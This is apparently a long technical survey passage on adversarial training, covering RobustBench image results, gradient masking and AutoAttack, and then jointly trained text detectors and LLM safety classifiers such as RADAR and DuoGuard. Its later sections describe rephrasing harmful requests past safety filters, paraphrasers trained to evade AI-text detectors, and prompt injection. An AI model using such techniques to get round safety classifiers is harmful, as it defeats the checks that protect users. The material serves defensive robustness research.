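In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. The classifier comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the 2024 paper that counted the computation in a PGD training step. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers and 16 times the basic number of filters, trained on data that included 300 million synthetic images. The ranking had no entries from 2025 or 2026, so the record had stood since 2024, at least among submitted classifiers.

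The second-ranked classifier adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same trained network. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would be the highest in the ranking, but drops to 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. RobustBench uses the lower figure because it ranks each classifier by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

Most of the progress since Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% has come from more data and larger networks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with 50 million and a larger network. Image quality seems to matter as well as quantity, since *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images and a network the same size as the larger one. The 2021 paper also reached 58.50% with a small 18-layer network,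 slightly more than the best entry with no added images, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), which reached 58.09% with a much larger network.

| Entry | Network | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
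| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| *Improving Robustness* | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| *Data filtering* | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| *LAS-AT* | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.66% | 57.61% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | None | 83.34% | 43.21% |
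| *Adversarial Training for Free!* | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Jang and colleagues | ResNet-20 | None | 78.91% | 34.95% |

Generative networks contribute to the most robust classifiers by producing additional training images, but the perturbations of those images still come from gradient steps.

No classifier trained with a perturbation generator ranks near the top. Jang and colleagues' classifier, trained with a recursive generator, ranks 90th of 99 with 34.95% robust accuracy. It is a small ResNet-20, which explains some of the gap, but a ResNet-32 trained without a generator, also a small network, reaches 43.48%. *LAS-AT* has the highest accuracy of the entries with a learned attacker, 57.61%, but its second network only chooses the settings for PGD. Neither Wang and Yu nor Jiang and colleagues have an entry. Wang and Yu's 44.28% is close to Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%,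 but it was measured with ten steps of PGD, which usually finds fewer errors than AutoAttack.

Jia and colleagues tested their learned starting point for FGSM with AutoAttack and got 51.17% accuracy on a larger network. That would rank about 72nd on the leaderboard, more than 22 points below the leader but only about 7 below the best entry trained without added images. Most of the gap to the leader therefore comes from data and scale, which a generator-based method could also use.

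## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the classifier mislabel more images. For example, FGSM reduced the accuracy of Wang and Yu's SVHN classifier more when the attack was computed on a PGD-trained copy than on the classifier itself, so the classifier's own gradients probably gave the attack a poor direction.

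### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes the gradients that FGSM and PGD follow either too small to use or too local to reliably guide even a short step.

The cross-entropy loss can cause a vanishing gradient by itself. Let $z_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability. The gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

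Suppose the score of the correct class is 110 higher than every other score. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores it as 0 and stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Dividing all the scores by 10 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it reduces the gap to 11 and makes the gradient nonzero again.

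*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the defence's gradient was zero, so 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Rescaling the scores made the same attack work.

Joint training can lead to masked gradients, because the objective rewards a low loss on the generator's perturbations however the classifier achieves it. The generator learns only through the classifier's gradients with respect to the pixels. If those become tiny or erratic, the generator stops improving, and the classifier has to handle only the patterns that the generator already produces. PGD adversarial training has the same weakness in principle, but PGD starts from a new random point for each picture and computes several gradients along the way, so the gradients would have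 to be misleading at many points.

A classifier can also resist only one generator's perturbations without masking its gradients. Because its gradients are still informative, PGD reveals this weakness immediately, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' image-only generator. Gradient masking is harder to detect because accuracy under PGD is also high.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a collapse of robustness during training with a single-step attack. The classifier still resists the attack it trains on, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero. This happened to Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained classifier. The collapse can also come late in training. When Jia and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM, their best checkpoint was still fairly robust, but their last one had no robustness left.

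A simple curve illustrates how this is possible. Let $s$ be the fraction of the budget that an attacker uses in the FGSM direction, and suppose the classifier's margin for the correct class is

$$m(s) = 1 - 6s(1-s).$$

The margin is 1 at the clean picture and falls as the attacker starts to move, so the gradient points in this direction. FGSM uses the whole budget and reaches $s = 1$, where the margin is 1 again and the label is correct. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches a margin of −0.125 after one step and −0.5 after two, so it succeeds. Training on FGSM perturbations does not include the points in between, where the margin is negative, so nothing in the loss corrects them.

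A generator also attacks in one pass, but it does not have to use the full budget. At $s = 1$ in the example, the loss rises as the perturbation shrinks, so gradient ascent pushes the generator back towards the dip. FGSM has no parameters that could learn this. However, the tanh layer slows the generator's move away from the full budget, because the layer's slope is almost zero there. The generator also gives the classifier only one perturbation of each picture at a time, so the classifier can still adapt to those points and not to the region around them.

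The limited evidence for generators suggests partial overfitting. Zhao and colleagues saw FGSM accuracy rise and PGD accuracy fall slightly as training continued, without a collapse. Wang and Yu's SVHN classifier shows the same imbalance more strongly, with far higher accuracy under FGSM than under PGD. The curve would also explain why FGSM perturbations from another network were more harmful than the classifier's own. Perturbations from another network point in a different direction, along which the margin may not recover at the full budget.

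### More steps, more restarts and other step sizes

The easiest check is to run PGD for longer and from several random starting points. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, it has not converged, and the reported figure is too high. Baytaş and Deb's CIFAR-10 classifier lost another 9 points of accuracy between 20 and 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues did this check properly by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps.

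Wang and Yu used no more than ten PGD steps in their tests. Their small jointly trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 28.5 points less accurate under ten-step PGD than under FGSM, compared with a drop of 6.5 points for the PGD-trained one. Such a large drop suggests that the loss curves sharply within the perturbation budget, in which case an attack with more steps could well find more errors.

The accuracy measured under PGD can be stable even if PGD has not found the worst case. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, often well below the value other attacks reach. They therefore developed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, so that it can cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints (after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of 100 iterations, and then more often), it halves the step size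 if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising. After each halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

Unusual step sizes can also reveal masking. Steps of twice the budget work badly against most classifiers, because the attack keeps jumping from one side of the allowed region to the other. Croce and Hein found a few defences against which these steps worked best. They likened such an attack to an informed random search, which succeeds where following the gradient closely fails.

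### Other losses

An attacker can avoid a vanishing cross-entropy gradient by using the raw scores. The CW loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

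where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 2, the CW loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −0.3. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the CW loss to −30 and leaves the DLR loss at −0.3.

The choice of loss matters more than the step-size rule. Across 43 classifiers, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD attack with cross-entropy loss and 54.00% under APGD with the same loss. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

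Attacks find still more adversarial examples when they target one wrong class at a time. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class currently looks closest, and may not find an adversarial example there. An attack with the targeted version of DLR tries nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

A drop in accuracy of ten points or more under a new loss is a strong sign of masking. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier differs by only half a point between cross-entropy and targeted DLR. Baytaş and Deb's CIFAR-10 classifier was 21 points less accurate under 100 steps of CW than under 100 steps of PGD. Wang and Yu used only cross-entropy in their FGSM and PGD attacks, so masking remains possible in all their white-box results.

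### Attacks without gradients

Misleading gradients cannot affect an attack that does not use them. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes gradient attacks as usually fast but brittle, and attacks that use only the classifier's scores or decisions as fairly reliable but slow. Square Attack, which Croce and Hein chose, changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. It has less information than a good white-box attack and should do less damage, so if it does more, the gradients are misleading.

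This check exposed the weakness of a defence called k-winners-take-all, which makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the input changes. Its accuracy was 32.34% under APGD with targeted DLR and 20.44% under Square Attack. Doubling Square Attack's queries to 10,000 and adding ten restarts lowered the accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

Transfer attacks provide a similar test because they use gradients from another network. Wang and Yu's SVHN classifier fails this test for FGSM but passes it for PGD, since white-box PGD did more damage than any of the six transfer attacks. The classifier's gradients are therefore misleading for a single large step but do not stop an attack that takes several steps.

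Jiang and colleagues ran several sanity checks on the classifiers they trained with gradient generators. On CIFAR-10, trying 100,000 random perturbations of each picture lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained with the one-step generator only from 85.84% to 82.67%, far less than PGD did. If random search had matched PGD, the gradients would have been useless to the attack. On CIFAR-100, they raised the PGD budget towards the full pixel range until the classifier got every picture wrong. A classifier that still labels pictures correctly at such a budget must be preventing the attack from finding perturbations that exist, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.

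### AutoAttack and adapted attacks

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all their settings in advance, so that nobody has to tune them for a new defence:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- APGD with targeted DLR, for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
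- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks is important because each one fails badly on at least one classifier. APGD with cross-entropy left one classifier's accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The equivalent gaps were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted DLR.

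Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic classifiers from published defences. They measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one classifier, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for 8. A drop of about 3 points is normal even for sound PGD training. A much larger drop means the original test was too weak, and a wide spread among AutoAttack's four attacks suggests gradient masking.

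AutoAttack is a minimum test, as Croce and Hein stress, because its attacks are not adapted to each defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated the search for attacks suited to a particular defence by combining reusable components, and their method outperformed AutoAttack in tests on 24 defences. One classifier listed on RobustBench, which contains a neural differential equation, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the test also included perturbations transferred from the classifier it was based on.

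The generator is not used after training, so an adapted attack has no extra component to bypass at test time. The attack could still exploit the training method, either by starting PGD from the generator's output or by transferring perturbations from several copies trained jointly with different seeds. If either approach does clearly more damage than AutoAttack, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is also too high.

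### What independent tests found

Croce and Hein's results include a classifier trained with a learned attacker, and also the adversarial interpolation method that Jiang and colleagues built on to get their highest figures. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under each part of AutoAttack. "Neural level sets" is the defence with the vanishing gradients.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
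|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Jang and colleagues | 78.91% | 37.76% | 34.96% | 35.50% | 44.33% | 34.95% | 37.40% |
| Feature Scatter | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |

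Jang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result holds up well. It lost 2.45 points, less than PGD training did, and the four attacks rank in the same order for both. RobustBench lists the same 34.95%. Their generator can therefore produce real robustness, but it receives loss gradients, so the result is little evidence about generators that see only the image.

On MNIST, AutoAttack reduced the same method's robust accuracy from a claimed 94.61% to 87.99%. Square Attack alone reduced it to 88.00%, while the best gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced it only to 93.56%. Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on almost every MNIST classifier tested, but its lead over the gradient attacks was largest on this one. Some gradient masking is likely, though the classifier remained fairly robust.

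Adversarial interpolation lost 32 points, from 68.7% to 36.45%, and RobustBench again gives the lower figure. Square Attack did more damage than APGD with cross-entropy, the pattern that masking produces. Feature Scatter, the source of Baytaş and Deb's distance measure, has the same pattern and lost 24 points.

These results cast doubt on the 79.20% accuracy that Jiang and colleagues reported under 100-step PGD after adding a gradient generator to adversarial interpolation. Their version of the baseline, adversarial interpolation alone, kept more than 60% accuracy under every white-box attack they reported, but AutoAttack reduced the original baseline, a somewhat smaller network, to 36.45%. Because the attacks Jiang and colleagues used did not reveal the baseline's weakness, we can't conclude from them that the generator improved its robustness. The combined method might still be better than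 the baseline, but finding out would require testing it with targeted attacks.

Croce and Hein did not test Wang and Yu's classifiers, so neither their study nor RobustBench has an AutoAttack figure to compare with the 44.28% for CIFAR-10.

### Training a new generator against the finished classifier

Joint training allows a check that other defences do not. The tester freezes the classifier, trains a new generator from random weights to attack it, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed test pictures. At a saddle point, no small change to the jointly trained generator would strengthen its attack. If the new generator lowers accuracy much more than the jointly trained one does, the classifier had learned to resist that particular generator.

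Wang and Yu trained new generators against both their jointly trained and their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| New generator | Jointly trained classifier | PGD-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 75.30% |
| Image, 8 filters | 74.66% | 72.74% |
| Image, 64 filters | 53.68% | 71.26% |
| Random noise | 85.91% | 74.13% |
| Label | 81.46% | 70.15% |

The jointly trained classifier lost 37 points against the wide image generator, while the PGD-trained one lost only 4. One would expect the reverse, because only the jointly trained classifier had been trained against a generator. The PGD-trained classifier went from 16 points behind to almost 18 points ahead.

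Comparing the generator with PGD helps to explain the difference. PGD cut the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by 34 points, and the wide image generator cut it by only about an eighth as much. That classifier's remaining weaknesses seem to vary from picture to picture, and a single network has trouble learning them. Against the jointly trained classifier, the generator cut accuracy by about four fifths as much as PGD did. Many of that classifier's weaknesses must therefore follow patterns that a generator can learn, and joint training should have removed those weaknesses.

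The results also cast doubt on how well joint training minimized its own objective. In that objective, Wang and Yu add the clean loss to the loss under the best generator. With error rates as a rough substitute for losses, the jointly trained classifier scores 8.92 + 46.32 = 55.24. The PGD-trained classifier scores 24.70 + 29.85 = 54.55, if the label generator is taken as the best generator against it. So a classifier trained without a generator does about as well on the joint objective. Cross-entropy could rank the two differently, and these error rates are from test images, but if joint training had clearly succeeded, its total should have been well below the PGD-trained classifier's.

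Joint training probably stopped well short of a saddle point. A lack of updates is unlikely to be the cause, because the original generator took five steps per round and received a million updates in total, five times as many as each new generator. The original generator had to follow a changing classifier, while the new ones trained against a fixed one.

Wang and Yu do not report the classifier's accuracy against the generator it trained with, which prevents a firm conclusion. If that accuracy was near 54%, the two networks may have reached a balance in which the generator still fooled the classifier on many pictures. If it was near 90%, the classifier had become much stronger than the generator. Anyone who repeats the experiment should record this accuracy at the end of joint training.

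The strength of the new generator also matters. If Wang and Yu had tried only the narrow image generator, they would have measured 74.66% and missed most of the problem. It makes sense to use a generator at least as large as the original, train it from several seeds and try more than one kind of input.

### The conflict over image-only generators

Wang and Yu's classifier kept 44.28% accuracy under ten-step PGD after training with a generator that saw only the image. Jiang and colleagues' classifier kept 0.01% under 20-step PGD after training with the same kind of input. Their methods differ in many ways:

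| | Wang and Yu | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator updates per classifier update | 5 | 1 |
| Penalty on the generator's gradient | Yes | No |
| Clean loss | Yes | No |
| Classifier | Small residual network | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Generator | Shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 | Keeps the full resolution |
| Classifier's learning rate | 0.1, no momentum mentioned | 0.1, momentum 0.9 |
| Generator's learning rate (Adam) | 0.002 | 0.001 |
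| Passes through the training set | 256 | 100 |
| PGD test | 10 steps of 0.0078 | 20 steps of 0.003 |
| Result reported | One run | Worst of five runs |

The PGD tests are unlikely to explain a difference of 44 points. Jiang and colleagues took more steps, but the steps were so short that their whole attack could change a pixel value less than Wang and Yu's could. Transfer attacks provide better evidence because masking in the target classifier does not affect them. When PGD perturbations were computed on an ordinary copy of the classifier, Wang and Yu's jointly trained classifier kept 79.48% accuracy, far more than their undefended one. In a similar test with a slimmer image-only generator, Jiang and colleagues measured 25.95% for the jointly trained classifier and 5.60% for the undefended one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 10.47% and 9.04%. Jiang and colleagues' classifier had therefore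 learned very little resistance to these perturbations, unlike Wang and Yu's.

Bad luck is also an unlikely cause. Although the worst of five runs could be a single failure, the slimmer generator also gave 0.01% on CIFAR-10, and it gave 0.05% on CIFAR-100. The size of the classifier can't be the whole explanation either, since Wang and Yu's wide network kept 49.55%. Leaving out the clean loss should put more pressure on the classifier to resist perturbations, although the clean loss may also make training more stable.

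The balance between the two networks' training speeds is the most plausible cause. With momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient moves a network about ten times as far per update. If Wang and Yu used no momentum, Jiang and colleagues' classifier moved about ten times as fast. Their generator took a fifth as many steps at half the learning rate. By this rough count, their classifier was about a hundred times faster relative to its generator than Wang and Yu's was. An image-only generator would fall far behind, and the classifier would get something close to ordinary training, which fits its 94.53% clean accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' gradient generators worked with the same settings, presumably because their input reflects changes in the classifier.

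Zhao and colleagues' results support this explanation. They mention neither extra generator steps nor a gradient penalty, and their image-only generators produced considerable robustness under 100-step PGD. But they set the classifier's learning rate to half the generator's so that the generator could keep up. They also kept the clean loss, so their experiment does not rule out that the clean loss made the difference.

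A direct test would start by running AutoAttack on a classifier trained with Wang and Yu's published code. If accuracy fell close to zero, their 44.28% would be the result of weak testing, and only the transfer results would still need much explanation. If it stayed near 40%, the robustness would have to come from the training. An experimenter could then train the same classifier and image-only generator with one or five generator steps, with and without the gradient penalty, and with and without the clean loss. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations would take 24 runs. Further runs should vary the classifier's learning rate and momentum, since these may matter more than the number of steps. If robustness disappears whenever the classifier moves much faster than the generator, whatever the other settings, then the generator's lag is the cause.

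## Joint training of text classifiers with a text generator

People also try to fool text classifiers. They can reword a machine-written essay until a detector classifies it as human-written, or rephrase a harmful request until a chatbot's safety filter lets it through. Several research groups have trained such classifiers together with a text generator and kept the classifier, as Wang and Yu did with images. They needed substitutes for the pixel budget and for the gradient that trains the generator.

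### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel value can change by one level in 255, but the smallest possible edit to text adds, deletes or replaces a whole token, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The budget ε therefore has no direct counterpart for text. Instead, the altered text has to keep its meaning, or at least its correct label. The tanh layer enforced the pixel budget, but no simple formula can enforce this requirement. If the generator alters a text so that its original label is no longer correct, it produces wrongly labelled training data.

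The generator's gradient is the other difficulty. A text generator computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random, and repeats the process with that token added to its input. A tiny change to the parameters $\phi$ changes the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the drawn token the same, so no useful gradient passes back through the draw. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, describe two common solutions. One replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. The other is reinforcement learning, which uses the classifier's output as a reward $r$ for each finished text. The generator can then follow

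$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tilde x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tilde x)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tilde x \mid x)\big],$$

where $p_\phi(\tilde x \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator rewrites text $x$ as $\tilde x$. The right-hand side needs only sampled rewrites and their rewards. If one rewrite has a reward of 0.9 and another 0.1, training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

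A text generator that learns only from the classifier's output gets much less information than Wang and Yu's image generator. It receives one number for a whole passage, with no indication of which words mattered, while theirs received a separate gradient for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Like a black-box attacker, though, it is unaffected by gradient masking because it does not use the classifier's gradients.

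### RADAR: a paraphraser and a detector

Hu and colleagues trained a detector of machine-written text with three language models. The first stays frozen and supplies the machine-written texts. It receives the first 30 tokens of each of 160,000 web documents and continues them to a length of up to 200 tokens. The second is the paraphraser, which rewrites these texts. The third is the detector, whose output $D_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a person wrote $x$. The detector minimises

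$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_\theta(x_h)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D_\theta(x_m))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D_\theta(\tilde x_m))\big],$$

where $x_h$ is a human text, $x_m$ a machine text and $\tilde x_m$ its paraphrase. The first two terms correspond to the clean loss in Wang and Yu's objective. The default λ is 0.5, because there are two machine texts for every human one.

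The paraphraser's reward is $D_\theta(\tilde x_m)$. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the generator. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa),\ \rho\}\, A\big] - 0.01\, S(\phi).$$

The ratio $\rho$ compares the paraphrase's probability under the current generator with its probability when the generator wrote it, and $\kappa$ limits the change. $A$ is the reward after normalisation over 256 samples. $S$ is an entropy term, which encourages varied paraphrases. (As printed, the loss limits how much an update can raise the probability of a good paraphrase but not how much it can lower that of a bad one. Standard PPO limits both.)

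Normalising the rewards helps when the detector is winning, because the best paraphrases still get a clearly positive $A$ even if every reward is between 0.001 and 0.01. In Wang and Yu's game, by contrast, the generator's gradient shrinks when the detector is winning.

As in Lee and colleagues' method, the game is not zero-sum, because the generator's reward is a probability and the detector's loss is a logarithm.

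Training alternates quickly between the two networks:

1. The paraphraser rewrites 256 machine texts, and the detector scores the results.
2. The paraphraser trains on these samples in batches of 32.
3. The detector trains on the same samples, together with the matching human and original machine texts.
4. The trainer discards the samples and measures the detector on validation texts.

The detector therefore always trains on paraphrases written before the paraphraser's latest updates. After training, Hu and colleagues keep the detector with the best validation score. In their algorithm, the validation set contains human texts and original machine texts but no paraphrases, so selecting a detector by this score does not directly favour robustness.

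RADAR does not filter out label errors. It labels texts by who wrote them, so a paraphrase counts as machine-written even if its meaning has changed. A correct label can still teach the detector little. For example, one machine-written test text was almost identical to the human original, with a few extra words at the end, and the detector gave it a 0.3% probability of being machine-written.

Hu and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives averages over eight language models and four sets of texts. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not used in training.

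| Detector | Original machine text | Paraphrased by RADAR's paraphraser | Paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| OpenAI's trained detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

Log rank, DetectGPT and entropy are statistics computed with a language model. RADAR is slightly worse than the best of the other detectors on original text and much better on text from the unseen paraphraser. Hu and colleagues report a 31.64% lead on the paraphrased text, which is the relative gain from 0.651 to 0.857.

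Unlike Wang and Yu, RADAR reports how well its detector does against its own paraphraser. The detector recognises the paraphrases more reliably than the original machine texts, so it had clearly beaten the paraphraser by the end of training. The paraphrases still fooled other detectors, such as log rank and DetectGPT, which usually rated them as more human than the human texts.

The detector also reached an AUROC of about 0.9 against Dipper, another paraphraser it had not seen in training. Hu and colleagues did not train a new paraphraser against the finished detector, which is the test that revealed the weakness of Wang and Yu's classifier.

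### DuoGuard: a generator of multilingual examples and a safety classifier

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* describes DuoGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe text in English, French, German and Spanish. Its developers started from about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. They used an 8-billion-parameter generator to write new examples, mainly to make up for the shortage in the other languages, and trained a half-billion-parameter classifier.

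The generator receives a text $x$, its label $y$ and a target language, and writes a new text $\tilde x$ that should have the same label. In theory, the two models play

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on generated texts. The second penalises the generator for moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the original generator. This penalty measures how much the generator has changed, not how much a text differs from its source, so it is not a budget in the earlier sense.

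For a fixed classifier, the best generator is

$$p_\phi(\tilde x \mid x, y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x \mid x, y)\; p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)^{-1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original generator produces two rewrites equally often, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. With β = 1, the best generator produces the harder rewrite 75% of the time. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, it would do so practically always.

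The paper's proof that the game converges needs a large β. Its condition is

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\beta\delta}\,\gamma^{-1-1/\beta} < 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the probability of either label, $\alpha$ one on the probability of any generated text, and $\delta$ one on the constant that normalises the best generator. With two labels and $N$ possible texts, $\gamma$ is at most ½, $\alpha$ at most $1/N$ and $\delta$ at most $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$. The left side is therefore at least $8N/\beta$, and the condition can hold only if β is more than eight times the number of possible texts. At such a β the generator would hardly change at all. The proof thus gives no assurance about the experiments, although training may still converge without it.

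In practice, the developers replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts. They chose it over PPO for stability and lower computation. Given a preferred text $\tilde x_w$ and a rejected one $\tilde x_l$, the standard DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\phi(\tilde x_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(\tilde x_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x_l \mid x)}\right),$$

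where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred text is one that the classifier mislabels. The classifier itself minimises cross-entropy, summed over 12 categories of harm.

### Filtering wrong labels

A generator can easily seem to fool a safety classifier by writing a harmless text when asked for a harmful one, because the classifier's correct answer then counts as an error. To filter out mislabeled texts, DuoGuard used the generator's original model to rate each new text from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). It kept texts rated 1 or 2 if the source text was safe, and 3 or more if the source was harmful. It also discarded refusals and any text whose length differed from the source by more than 200 characters.

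The same ratings determine the preference pairs. A preferred text has to fool the classifier and have a rating that matches its label. The rejected text normally has a matching rating too but does not fool the classifier. If there is no such text, the developers use one that fools the classifier but has the wrong rating, which trains the generator not to fool the classifier with text that doesn't match its label.

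Even a small rate of wrong labels can do a lot of damage, because a text enters the training set only if the classifier's output differs from its label. Suppose 1,000 texts pass the filter, 50 of them with wrong labels, and the classifier classifies 95% of texts correctly, whether or not their labels are right. Its output then differs from the label on about 48 of the 950 correctly labelled texts and about 48 of the 50 wrongly labelled ones, so about half of the new training data would have wrong labels. The paper does not estimate the actual rate of wrong labels.

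### Long rounds and DuoGuard's results

DuoGuard alternates between training the classifier and the generator in long rounds. In each round, the generator takes about 48 hours to write eight new texts per source text. The developers add the misclassified texts to the training set and retrain the classifier from scratch, again for stability, which takes about 10 hours. Training the generator with DPO takes about 16 more hours. They report results for two rounds after the initial training.

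The generator had little chance to adapt in only two rounds. It produced the first round's texts before any DPO training, yet the classifier already improved substantially in the three other languages. This gain comes from additional multilingual data, selected by the classifier's errors, not from a generator that had learned to attack. Only the second round could benefit from the trained generator, and the paper has no comparison in which the generator stays frozen for both rounds.

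The table gives F1 scores for English, which combine the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. LlamaGuard3 is a safety classifier from Meta.

| Test set | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | LlamaGuard3, 1 billion | LlamaGuard3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 43.4 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 36.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 22.3 | 54.0 |
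| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 45.2 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard's average is 11.5 points above that of LlamaGuard3, a classifier 16 times its size. DuoGuard has an advantage on ToxicChat and BeaverTails because its initial data include their training sets. Without those two tests, its lead is about 9 points, and without RTP-LX as well, LlamaGuard3 is 2 points ahead. The developers also used DuoGuard's final data to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on which the smaller LlamaGuard3 is based. This model averaged 75.7 in English, so the data help other classifiers too.

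None of these tests involves an attacker who adapts to the classifier. The results are evidence of better accuracy on ordinary test sets, especially in languages with little data, but not of robustness.

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) also train a small safety classifier in repeated rounds, using reinforcement learning to guide the generator towards difficult examples. They report that small models can match or surpass larger ones at content moderation.

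*DataSentinel* (2025) applies the min-max approach to detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a language model inside the data it processes. It alternates between optimising a set of contaminated texts against the current detector and fine-tuning the detector on them. This is closer to PGD adversarial training than to joint training, because it optimises the attack texts directly instead of training a generator to write them.

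### Tests on unseen attacks and a comparison with embedding gradients

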